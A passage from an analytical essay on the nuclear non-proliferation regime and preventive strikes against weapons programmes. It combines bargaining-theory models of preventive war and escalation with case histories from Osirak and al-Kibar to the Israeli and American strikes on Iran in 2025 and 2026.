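Any one state can block agreement at a conference that works by consensus. If each of the about 130 states that took part had an independent 1 per cent chance of rejecting the text, the chance of agreement would have been only 27 per cent. Three failures in a row are therefore poor evidence that the parties are about to leave, and their legal obligations don't depend on a final document.

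More worryingly, the drafts show that the five recognised nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their own arsenals, though they disagreed about almost everything else. References to a successor to New START and to a halt in making material for bombs disappeared. Two paragraphs, including one that criticised North Korea's weapons, were also cut, apparently because Russia objected. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the nuclear states still protected their privileges but no longer agreed on whom to police.

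The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes how this came about. Russia and China once backed UN sanctions on North Korea, and Russia helped negotiate the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. The United States abandoned that agreement in 2018. Since 2022 Russia has bought weapons from both North Korea and Iran for its war in Ukraine, and it now opposes American efforts against their nuclear programmes. China buys much of Iran's oil and has resisted new sanctions on North Korea. Russia is more tempted to protect North Korea and Iran now that they supply weapons it badly needs. In the earlier example, this corresponds to raising T from 4 to 8, which more than doubled the discount factor that cooperation requires. American policy has also lowered R, because partners have less reason to enforce agreements that the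 United States may drop.

This decline could reinforce itself. Kaplow (2014) finds strong evidence in data on the nuclear regime that its record of violations affects whether other states comply. Iran will be an important case. By October 2026 the IAEA had reported it to the UN Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026), where Russia and China have vetoes. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) describes growing calls in Iran to reconsider its NPT membership, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. Press TV is a state broadcaster, so this may be partly a bargaining move. The treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, in 2003, and it tested a bomb three years later.

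### Cooperation or difficulty

Perhaps this gives diplomacy too much credit. Most countries could never have produced the plutonium or enriched uranium a bomb needs, so on this view most of the treaty's promises came from states that could not have built one anyway.

Technical difficulty is part of why states hold back, but it can't be the main reason in the cases that matter most. More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, and only ten have built them, including South Africa, which dismantled its six bombs before joining the NPT in 1991. Sweden and West Germany were among those that stopped, though they were much richer and had better industries than Pakistan and North Korea, which succeeded. Japan has more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for about a thousand bombs by the IAEA's measure of eight kilograms per bomb.

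Designing a nuclear bomb is not the hard part either. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design within about three years.

The difficulty of building a nuclear bomb made cooperation against its spread manageable. A bomb needs fissile material, and few countries could supply the equipment to make it, so a small club could control much of the trade. The plants were also large enough for inspectors and satellites to watch without searching every army base. Cooperation in turn made the bomb harder to build. A state that could have bought a reprocessing plant in 1970 had to steal, smuggle or invent the parts a decade later. It is therefore a mistake to treat difficulty and cooperation as rival explanations and ask how much credit each deserves.

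Lack of interest is a third and probably important explanation. Many governments had no enemy that justified building a nuclear bomb, or had an ally that already had one. Most states don't have germ or chemical weapons either, even though these are easier to make than nuclear ones, the germ weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the chemical weapons treaty has weak penalties. Soldiers often find such weapons unreliable and public disgust discourages their use, so few armies want them and the treaties against them are easy to keep.

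Comparing NPT members with non-members isn't a reliable way to measure the treaty's effect. The comparison can overstate the effect because states that don't want the bomb are more likely to join. It can also understate it because the superpowers put pressure on non-members too, and some of them held back. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that the regime reduced proliferation substantially, while earlier studies had found otherwise. I find their theory more convincing from the individual cases than from the averages, at least for American allies.

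 The South Korean and Taiwanese programmes stopped under heavy American pressure, and both countries had the industry to continue.

Uranium enrichment is also getting easier to do and to hide. The American gaseous diffusion plant of the 1940s was among the largest buildings in the world, while a centrifuge plant of useful size can fit inside a mountain. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant that Iran declared in 2025 is, or whether it contains any nuclear material.

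## Why states strike first, and how strikes multiply

A government that cannot find a rival's enrichment plant, or does not trust the treaty that limits it, may consider attacking while the rival is still weak. But war destroys things that both sides want, so some settlement ought to leave both better off. Even if they want something that cannot be divided, such as a holy city, they could draw lots with the same odds as the war instead of fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that such a settlement always exists, but that states sometimes fight because they cannot bind themselves to keep it.

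### The promise a rising state cannot make

When a state's rival is about to get a powerful new weapon, both sides would prefer a promise from the rival not to exploit it to a war. But Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that such a deal fails because both know nothing will bind the rival to its promise once it is dominant. This is called a commitment problem. The rival can offer compensation while it is still weak, but only as much as it has at that point.

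Suppose the two states are arguing over something worth 1 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, owning it forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The stronger state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now, but only a 50 per cent chance once its rival has the weapon next year. The winner keeps everything for good, and the war costs the stronger state c. Fighting now is therefore worth

8 − c.

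If the state stays at peace, the most it can get this year is the whole stake, worth 1. From next year its rival will concede only enough to stop it from fighting, which is 5 − c, or nothing if a war would cost more than 5. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × max(5 − c, 0).

If c is 3, war is worth 5 and peace 2.8. If c is 6, war is worth 2 and peace 1. The state does better by attacking whenever c is below 7, even if it is sure its rival would never attack.

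Suppose a state that attacks loses 1 directly and runs a chance e of an escalation in which it loses another 100, ten times what the stake is worth. It attacks whenever its expected loss, 1 + 100e, is below 7, which means whenever e is below 6 per cent.

This assumes that the armed rival will take everything it can. But war would hurt the rival too, so it could credibly offer more than the bare minimum. Powell's condition allows for this and gives a much lower threshold. If war would hurt both sides equally, an attack is certain only when c is below about 1.3, which corresponds to an escalation risk of about 0.3 per cent. Between 1.3 and 7, the outcome depends on how hard the rival is likely to bargain once it has the weapon. A government with a record of moderation is therefore in less danger of attack than a greedy one, even though neither can bind its future behaviour. The examples below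 assume a greedy rival, so they show the temptation to attack at its strongest.

Powell's general result is that bargaining fails when power shifts by more, in a single period, than the two sides would save by not fighting. For very patient states this means

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the change in the chance of winning and d is the share of the stake that war would destroy. If the chance changes by 0.3, they will fight if war would destroy less than about 23 per cent of the stake.

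The shift also has to be sudden. Powell discusses a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which concessions, such as territory, make the other side stronger. The states never fight if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, but they may fight if a single concession shifts it a lot, as giving up a mountain pass might. A first working bomb probably causes a large shift, while a few hundred extra centrifuges usually don't.

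A state may also attack because deterrence is too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of indefinitely maintaining enough force to deter the Soviet Union would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". In Powell's model, at least one of two patient states prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of their resources than they spend on arms every year. If they spend 10 per cent between them, at least one would prefer a war that destroyed 8 per cent. Nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so this motive is strongest before the rival has a nuclear arsenal.

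### Programmes nobody can see

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that there would be no preventive war if everyone could see a state decide to build a weapon. The state would know that its adversaries would attack, so it wouldn't start. But if it thinks it can hide the programme, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before they find out. Its adversaries know this, so they may strike without conclusive evidence that it is building one.

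Suppose a strike does the state that launches it 2 units of harm, and facing a newly armed rival does it 10. The state is then better off striking once there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the rival is arming. Suppose also that one suspect in twenty is arming, and that spies report a programme 80 per cent of the time when there is one and 10 per cent when there isn't. After such a report, the chance that the programme exists is about 30 per cent. The state therefore strikes, and about seven times in ten it hits a country that had no programme. If its air force reduces the harm the state suffers from striking, the state will act on weaker evidence and make more of these mistakes.

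States often know that a rival has a weapons programme but not how close it is to success. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models this situation. In the model, a state is more likely to attack when the coming shift in power is large, likely and durable. A large shift isn't enough, because a state has little reason to fight now over a weapon its rival probably won't have for decades.

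In the earlier example, the rival was certain to succeed within a year. The table shows what happens if success is less likely and the stronger state keeps the whole stake until the rival succeeds.

| Rival's chance of success each year | Highest total cost at which attacking pays | Highest escalation risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 7 | 6 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 6.2 | 5.2 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 3.4 | 2.4 per cent |
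| 10 per cent | 0.7 | none, since the attack itself costs 1 |

A weapons programme usually becomes more likely to succeed over time, so a worried state may wait before attacking. If the escalation risk is 2 per cent, an attack means a loss of 3 for the attacker and becomes worthwhile once the rival's yearly chance of success passes about 19 per cent. Suppose that chance is 5 per cent in the first year, then rises to 10, 15 and 20. The state's best choice is to wait three years and attack at the start of the fourth if the rival still lacks the weapon, even though there is a 27 per cent chance that the rival will have it by then.

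Bas and Coe think something like this happened to the United States. In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping "one on Stalin". He did not attack, and three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Historians have often attributed American restraint to moral doubts or lack of military preparation. Bas and Coe add that American officials expected the Soviets to take much longer to build one.

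*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) develops the argument for cases where the watching state sees its rival's progress only imperfectly. Depending on chance, the rival may get a bomb unexpectedly, or suspected progress may lead to a crisis or a war that may be mistaken. The paper also finds that slowing a programme or monitoring it better can encourage proliferation. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that sabotage may also backfire.

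The example above suggests one way this could happen. If sabotage keeps the rival's yearly chance of success at 15 per cent instead of 20, the state never attacks, and the rival has a 56 per cent chance of getting the weapon within five years. The state may accept that because it has avoided a war, but other governments will notice that a slow programme can escape attack.

Better information doesn't always make states less willing to fight. Powell points out that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

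### War before anyone has the weapon

Bas and Coe show that war can start even before either state has the new weapon. If both states expect whichever gets it first to attack to keep its monopoly, peace now is worth less to both because it probably won't last. The state with the worse prospects may then decide to fight at once.

Bas and Coe see a preventive motive even in the Six-Day War, which is usually classed as pre-emptive. They argue that Egypt's worry about Israel's unfinished nuclear programme helped to bring on the war, though historians dispute this. They also discuss the Musket Wars of the early nineteenth century, in which Māori tribes that had just bought guns from European traders tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none. Bas and Coe think the attackers wanted to win before their neighbours could buy guns too. The Europeans who invented the guns had no part in these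 quarrels, which shows that weapons developed for a contest between great powers can lead to wars far away once they spread.

### The fear of being struck first

Two states whose power isn't changing may still attack each other if striking first gives an advantage. Each may want peace but worry that the other will attack out of fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to two rational players, with a small initial chance of attack growing through a "multiplier" effect as their fears compound.

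To see how the multiplier could work, suppose two governments each begin with a 10 per cent chance of attacking for their own reasons, and each percentage point of fear that the other will attack adds half a point to that chance. The first 10 points add 5, those add 2.5, and so on, until both reach 20 per cent. If each point of fear adds 0.8 of a point, both reach 50 per cent, and if it adds 0.9, both are certain to attack. So a modest increase in how strongly governments react to fear can lead to a war that neither wanted.

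Powell shows that a first-strike advantage has something in common with preventive war. A state that does not attack today gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of power. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) for this reason call the two mechanisms strategically equivalent. If each of two equal states would win 60 per cent of the time by attacking and 40 per cent if attacked, no division of the stake will satisfy both when war would destroy less than about 17 per cent of it.

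The two motives for striking first call for different remedies. Preventive war requires only one worried state, which may have years to think about it, while reciprocal fear requires two, which may have only hours. Bas and Coe quote Fearon's remark that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a future attack. Reassuring such a state that nobody plans to attack it will therefore do little good. Reassurance can help a great deal when the fear is reciprocal, and so can a second-strike capability. But a second-strike capability is no remedy for preventive war, since it is often what the attacker wants to stop its rival from building.

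Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argues that potential enemies can cooperate to improve their military postures against surprise attack without giving up their own defence. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, notes that guarding against surprise attack can mean allowing more missiles rather than fewer. If each missile has a 50% chance of destroying one enemy missile, a country with ten missiles keeps about five after an attack by ten, while a country with a hundred keeps about fifty after an attack by a hundred, and an attacker has much more to fear from fifty.

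The two motives may overlap when a country has just finished its first few nuclear weapons. Its enemy has a last chance to prevent a larger arsenal. The new nuclear state knows this, so it may feel it has to use its weapons or lose them.

### Small risks, many times over

Governments can't simply decide how likely a limited strike is to escalate. Schelling (1980) compares the brink of war to a curved slope on which anyone might slip, rather than a cliff edge where people can safely decide whether to jump. Leaders may believe a false alarm, officers may use their authority in ways their government wouldn't have, and both sides may commit themselves to positions they can't retreat from. A limited war can therefore greatly raise the chance of a major one even if everyone is trying to keep it limited.

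The risk of disaster also grows the longer a crisis lasts. Schelling considers a country that exposes itself and its opponent to a 1 per cent risk of disaster for each week the opponent refuses to comply. He thinks this threat may make sense if the opponent can comply quickly. Over a year, though, the risk reaches about 41 per cent.

Repeated strikes have the same problem. If each carries a 5 per cent chance of escalation, the chance of at least one of twenty strikes escalating is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Yet in the earlier example each strike is worth making on its own, because its 5 per cent risk is below the 6 per cent limit.

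A strike with a 5 per cent risk of disaster has an average loss of 6, which leaves the state with 2, compared with 1 from peace. Twenty such strikes therefore gain the state 20 on average, even though at least one of them will probably end in disaster.

However, the striker's expected gain is small compared with what it risks. If the real risk is 7 per cent, striking brings an expected loss, and no government can estimate such risks to within two percentage points. Having more possible strikers makes this worse, because any one of them can start the war. If five states are each able to attack the same programme, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of badly underestimating the danger, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

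The calculation also omits other countries' losses. If they too lose 100 in an escalation, each strike gains the striker 1 on average while they lose 5. A striker that counted their losses as its own would attack only if the risk of escalation were below 3 per cent.

Leaders may not even count all of their own country's losses. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction goes to war because victory would help it stay in power. Suppose the faction has a 50 per cent chance of keeping power if it settles and an 80 per cent chance if it wins a war, and gets nothing if it loses power. If its country has an 80 per cent chance of winning, no peaceful division of the stake will satisfy both the faction and the other state. This is true even if war would destroy 30 per cent of the stake and the balance of power between the countries is not about to change.

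So far, we have assumed that winning settles the matter permanently. Bas and Coe note that a limited attack would probably be less destructive than a full war but might need repeating. Suppose the attacker loses 6 with each strike and only delays the rival, but keeps the whole stake in the meantime. Striking is then better than letting the rival arm only if each strike delays it by at least eleven years. A strike that delays the rival by two or three years may look like a success at the time but leave the attacker worse off than if it had let the rival arm.

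### How the target responds

A government that expects an attack can try to hide its programme, finish it quickly or spread it over many sites.

Hiding a weapons programme works because the attacker wants to wait until the programme is close to success. If the attacker can follow every step, it can strike just before the target gets the weapon. If it can see nothing, it has to guess. In the earlier example, a state that guessed a steady 15 per cent chance of success each year would never attack, and its rival would eventually get the weapon. Telling the attacker that progress is slow won't help, because every government would say that, whether or not it was true. Bas and Coe point out that a target whose progress really is slow may sometimes do better to let inspectors confirm it. A target that is doing well has reason to keep them out. Hiding is risky, though, because a frightened adversary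 may assume the worst, as Debs and Monteiro describe.

A target that hurries its programme is vulnerable for less time, but an attacker that notices has a strong reason to strike immediately. Hurrying therefore works best in secret. If the attacker thinks the programme has a 15 per cent chance of success each year, it will expect success to take between six and seven years on average. If the real chance is 40 per cent, the average is two and a half years. Once attackers learn that their rivals hurry in secret, they will raise their estimates of the chance of success and strike earlier, which gives the next target even more reason to hurry.

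Dispersing a programme across many sites makes an attack on it less likely to succeed. If bombers have a 95 per cent chance of destroying each site, they have only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of ten, even if they know where all ten are. In the example, cutting the attacker's chance of victory from 80 to 60 per cent lowers the escalation risk it will accept from 6 per cent to 4. Dispersal may therefore prevent an attack, but an attack that comes anyway will be larger, involve more places and probably be harder to keep limited. The target also has more sites to guard against theft and accidents.

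A target can also deliberately make escalation more likely, for example by threatening to fire conventional missiles at the attacker's cities. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it will accept to prevail. If both sides know who is more resolute, the less resolute side backs down at the start and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each side thinks it is probably the more resolute. A target that raises the risk may therefore be safe if both sides know how much risk the attacker will accept, but in great danger if it has misjudged that limit.

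### Could strikes prevent more strikes?

Supporters of counter-proliferation can reply that one successful strike may frighten other governments into giving up their programmes. If twenty governments would otherwise build the weapon, and strikes on two of them deter the other eighteen, the chance of an escalation falls from 64 per cent to about 10. Debs and Monteiro's argument supports this reply when programmes are visible, because a government that expects to be caught has little reason to begin.

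Deterrence is a much weaker reason to strike when programmes are easy to hide. A government that sees another country's reactor bombed may decide not to build one, or to build one underground. It may also conclude that only countries without the weapon get bombed. Its choice probably depends on how badly it wants the weapon and how good the attacker's intelligence is. Mistaken strikes weaken deterrence in any case, because a government that expects to be attacked whether or not it arms has little to lose by arming.

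Another reply is that a strong coalition makes escalation less likely, because the target has no hope of winning and nobody to turn to for help. This seems right, but attackers who feel safer may also attack more often. Powell finds a similar effect with American missile defence. Unless it were extremely effective, it would probably raise the risk of a nuclear weapon hitting the United States, because Washington would press its interests harder in a crisis. If a coalition cut the escalation risk from 5 to 2 per cent per strike, it would take about fifty-one strikes to reach the same 64 per cent chance of disaster, so the coalition would have to attack far more often to lose all the benefit.

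A coalition may do more good by making strikes rarer. If its members include the countries that escalation would hurt, and each can refuse, they have to count losses that a state striking alone would ignore. They can also compare their intelligence before acting. The coalition loses both advantages if one powerful member decides and the others follow.

The last reply is that a verified deal could remove the reason for attacking. The commitment problem doesn't rule this out, but it limits what kind of deal can work. A promise to behave well after getting the weapon is useless, while a deal that keeps the rival from getting it prevents the shift in power altogether. Verification doesn't have to be perfect, either. If an attack costs 3, the state in the example prefers a deal as long as the rival's chance of secretly succeeding stays below about 19 per cent a year. If the deal also gives the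 rival 30 per cent of the stake every year, that chance has to stay below about 7 per cent, so a generous deal needs better inspection. (Inspection can itself help an attacker, as Coe and Vaynman showed.)

Timing also makes such deals difficult. In a separate theory, Bas and Coe argue that states can reach a deal only if damaging conflict would follow without one. They are most likely to agree either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. An early deal relies on the threat of sanctions. A late deal relies on the threat of immediate attack, but has to offer the target more because the target is closer to having the weapon. A government that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep building. Great powers that want early deals therefore have to convince others that no better offer is coming, which is hard if they have made a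 generous late offer before.

### Where containment becomes self-destruction

Whether a policy of striking contains a weapon or becomes self-destructive depends heavily on r, the average number of further strikes each strike makes necessary. More strikes may be needed because the target rebuilds or because other governments start programmes to protect themselves. If r is below 1, a single strike leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) strikes, counting the first, which is two if r is 0.5, ten if r is 0.9 and twenty if r is 0.95. If r is 1 or more, the expected number has no limit.

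In the example, a state should accept a total cost of up to 7. If the later strikes only protect what the first one won, and if we ignore the fact that some of their costs come later, the policy pays when

(1 + 100e)/(1 − r) < 7.

| Escalation risk per strike | Highest r at which striking pays | Highest r if other countries lose as much and the striker counts it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.86 |
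| 1 per cent | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 2 per cent | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 5 per cent | 0.14 | striking never pays |

A state that considers one strike at a time in effect assumes that r is zero, or that no strike leads to another. It will accept a 5 per cent risk, even though at that risk the policy becomes self-destructive if more than about one strike in seven leads to another.

The other parameters matter mostly because they change r, e or the limit of 7. A strike lowers r if it sets a programme back by decades or frightens other governments into stopping. Hiding or dispersing a programme raises r, as do strikes that delay it only briefly. Powerful friends of the target raise e. The limit falls if the weapon would shift power only a little, if the rival is unlikely to get it soon, or if the rival would probably use its new strength with restraint.

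As a technology gets cheaper, r is likely to rise, because a bombed programme is easier to rebuild and more governments can start one. A single strike might contain a weapon that takes a whole country ten years to build, but if a small team can rebuild it in a few months, the attacker will have to keep striking.

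## What attacks on weapons programmes have achieved

Since 1941, states have attacked the nuclear sites of countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times, nearly always during wars fought for other reasons. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, which they took to be the bottleneck in the German programme. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* recounts that the first raid failed in 1942, the plant lost a few months' production after a bombing in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany in 1944. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's unfinished reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991, 1993 and 1998.

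*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes up to that year, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Useful questions about each attack are what it destroyed, how long it delayed the programme, what the target did next and how far the fighting spread.

### Which programmes attract attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which one state struck another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered it. They found statistically that a history of violent conflict between the two states was one of the circumstances that made this more likely. The estimated effect was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which would be unlikely to arise by chance. Other researchers reran the analysis with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and got the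 same number, which confirms the arithmetic but not their judgements about which plans were serious.

Authoritarian governments are also more likely to be attacked. Every non-nuclear state in Fuhrmann's survey that was attacked was undemocratic, even though Australia, Britain, France and India, all democracies, considered or built a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States accept serious consequences if they believe the target might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. Fuhrmann's individual cases seem to contradict this. George W. Bush refused to bomb Syria's reactor because he expected "severe blowback", and Indian officials who decided against attacking Pakistan worried about world opinion. But leaders who decide against a strike naturally mention its drawbacks, and leaders who went ahead may have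 faced drawbacks just as serious.

The two scholars had little data. By their own count, the years they analysed include only one peacetime strike, so their results come mostly from wartime attacks and from plans that nobody carried out. In 2012 they thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. That changed in 2024, when the two countries exchanged missile and air strikes, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

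They also found that some attacks had hindered the target's progress. It helped if the target had concentrated its facilities in one place, if the attacker knew where they all were, and if the attack scared off foreign suppliers that the target needed.

### Two reactors

Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981 met these conditions well. It destroyed the French-supplied reactor, which was not yet running, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France refused to help again. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate. Libya hoped to bomb Israel's Dimona plant in return, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest.

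The length of the delay is much less clear. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no determined weapons effort before the raid, and that the raid produced one. Saddam Hussein released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar went on to lead a secret programme to enrich uranium. By her account, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, later said that the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. (Hamza also exaggerated Iraq's progress in the years before 2003, so his figures deserve some suspicion.)

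Defenders of the raid reply that with a working reactor, Iraq might have had plutonium by 1991. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. However, French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching the reactor, making it hard to divert plutonium unnoticed. The raid may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by years or brought it closer.

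Bombing alone didn't end the secret programme either. In 1991 many American bombs missed, and some plants weren't attacked because the United States didn't know they existed. UN inspectors, whom Iraq had to admit after losing the war, found and dismantled most of what was left. If Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, the Osirak raid might have led to Iraq getting the bomb.

Syria provides a stronger argument for bombing. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar, which Syria was building secretly with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more, and did not retaliate. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018, and Syria could hardly justify retaliating over a reactor it denied having. Few leaders condemned the raid.

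Investigators have never found a replacement for the reactor, so the delay has lasted nineteen years so far. The civil war that began in 2011 explains part of it, because the government had more urgent problems. Syria also depended more on foreign help than Iraq, which had oil money and thousands of engineers. But Islamic State fighters later held the area around al-Kibar for several years, and it would have been dangerous for them to capture an operating reactor.

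### Sabotage in Iran

Sabotage can delay a programme without sending bombers. Around 2009 the United States and Israel put a computer worm called Stuxnet into Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, though neither has officially admitted it. The worm made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while showing operators normal readings. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 machines, and no war followed. Some American officials spoke of a delay of up to two years, while sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of low-enriched uranium kept rising.

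Later operations had worse consequences. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's earlier weapons research, and within days the Iranian parliament passed a law requiring more enrichment and less inspection. The IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021. That April an explosion cut the power at Natanz and wrecked centrifuges, and within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time.

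The United States had already left the 2015 nuclear agreement and restored sanctions, so Iran had other reasons to raise the pressure and might have enriched uranium to 60 per cent anyway. But the sabotage gave it an occasion to do so, and inspectors can no longer find the uranium it began to make that week.

### The invasion of Iraq

In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over a nuclear programme that had ended in 1991, as American investigators later confirmed. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the IAEA said that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme.

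The invasion therefore overthrew Iraq's government but destroyed no nuclear weapons programme. It arguably prevented a future one, since Saddam wanted to start again once sanctions ended. It also led to an insurgency and a civil war that killed about 4,500 American soldiers and far more than 100,000 Iraqis and gave rise to Islamic State.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq had mixed effects on other governments. Libya gave up its own weapons programme that December, after talks that began around the time of the invasion, though it had wanted relief from sanctions for years, and an American and British operation had just seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for it. US intelligence later judged that Iran stopped designing nuclear weapons in autumn 2003. But North Korea said the war showed that disarming through inspection invites attack. After NATO helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi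 in 2011, North Korea cited his fate as further proof.

### Strikes that governments declined

President Kennedy worried a great deal about a Chinese bomb. American planners considered using tactical nuclear weapons against China's facilities, or sending Taiwanese saboteurs to the mainland. In July 1963, Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme, or at least accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

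A State Department study argued that a small Chinese arsenal would barely change the balance of power, and that bombing would do serious political damage and only delay the arsenal. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one the next month.

Five years later the superpowers' roles were reversed. In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The Americans made clear that they disapproved. The Soviet Union may have been planning an attack, or it may have wanted China to hear about the question and agree to negotiate, as China did that autumn. By 1969 China had tested a hydrogen bomb, so an attack would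 have been far more dangerous than in 1963.

Each superpower had wanted the other's consent, and neither gave it. In the 1970s the Soviet Union also asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant. The Americans refused, but both governments put pressure on South Africa. It called off a planned test in 1977 but still built six bombs.

Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off. Fuhrmann describes this as a last-minute decision and thinks the raid might well have started a war. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. American commanders expected a full-scale war to kill or wound about 52,000 Americans and 490,000 South Korean soldiers in its first ninety days. The United States negotiated the Agreed Framework instead of attacking.

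Decisions not to attack also had harmful consequences. North Korea now has dozens of warheads. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran the Kahuta plant, later supplied Iran's centrifuge technology, so a successful raid there in the early 1980s might have prevented much of the trouble over Iran's enrichment at Natanz. It might also have led to a war between India and Pakistan. No evidence can settle which outcome was more likely, but the people who declined these strikes faced serious danger either way.

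### Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States hit three nuclear facilities on 22 June. According to Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025), the attacks destroyed plants that prepared uranium for enrichment or turned it into metal, and damaged the main enrichment facilities and a centrifuge factory. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly all the centrifuges at the three known sites (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

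Even so, US intelligence estimates imply that the strikes added only six to nine months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb. The estimate was three to six months before the strikes and about a year afterwards, according to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026).

Destroying 22,000 Iranian centrifuges gains little time if the uranium already enriched to 60 per cent survives and Iran can hide or build 200 more centrifuges. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, by the standard formula for enrichment work. About 170 of Iran's better centrifuges could finish enriching enough for one bomb in less than a month. Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and make a weapon, and most of the delay added by the attacks probably comes from damage to its ability to do this.

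These estimates measure the time from a decision to build a bomb, and Iran seems not to have made that decision. Zimmt (2025) writes in *The Second Imposed War* that Ali Khamenei, Iran's leader, refrained from ordering a weapon, apparently because he feared the consequences for the country. Iran could have enriched its stockpile to weapons grade within two weeks, and it treated that ability as a deterrent and as insurance for the regime. If Khamenei would never have ordered a weapon, the strikes did not delay one.

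The fighting stayed limited. Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel, and the Israeli and American strikes killed roughly a thousand in Iran. Iran fired at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June.

The attack did more lasting damage to inspection. Reuters reports that Iran declared its new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June and that the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement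 the same day.

The bombing was only one cause of the breakdown in inspections. Iran had restricted inspection since 2021, and the IAEA's board found it in breach of its obligations the day before Israel attacked. The UN Security Council also restored its sanctions in September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement before cancelling it. Still, inspectors were checking the known enriched uranium until the bombing began, and they have not checked it since.

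### The war of 2026

In early February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium. The agency had no inspectors there to look inside. Its head, Rafael Grossi, attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again two days after the second round.

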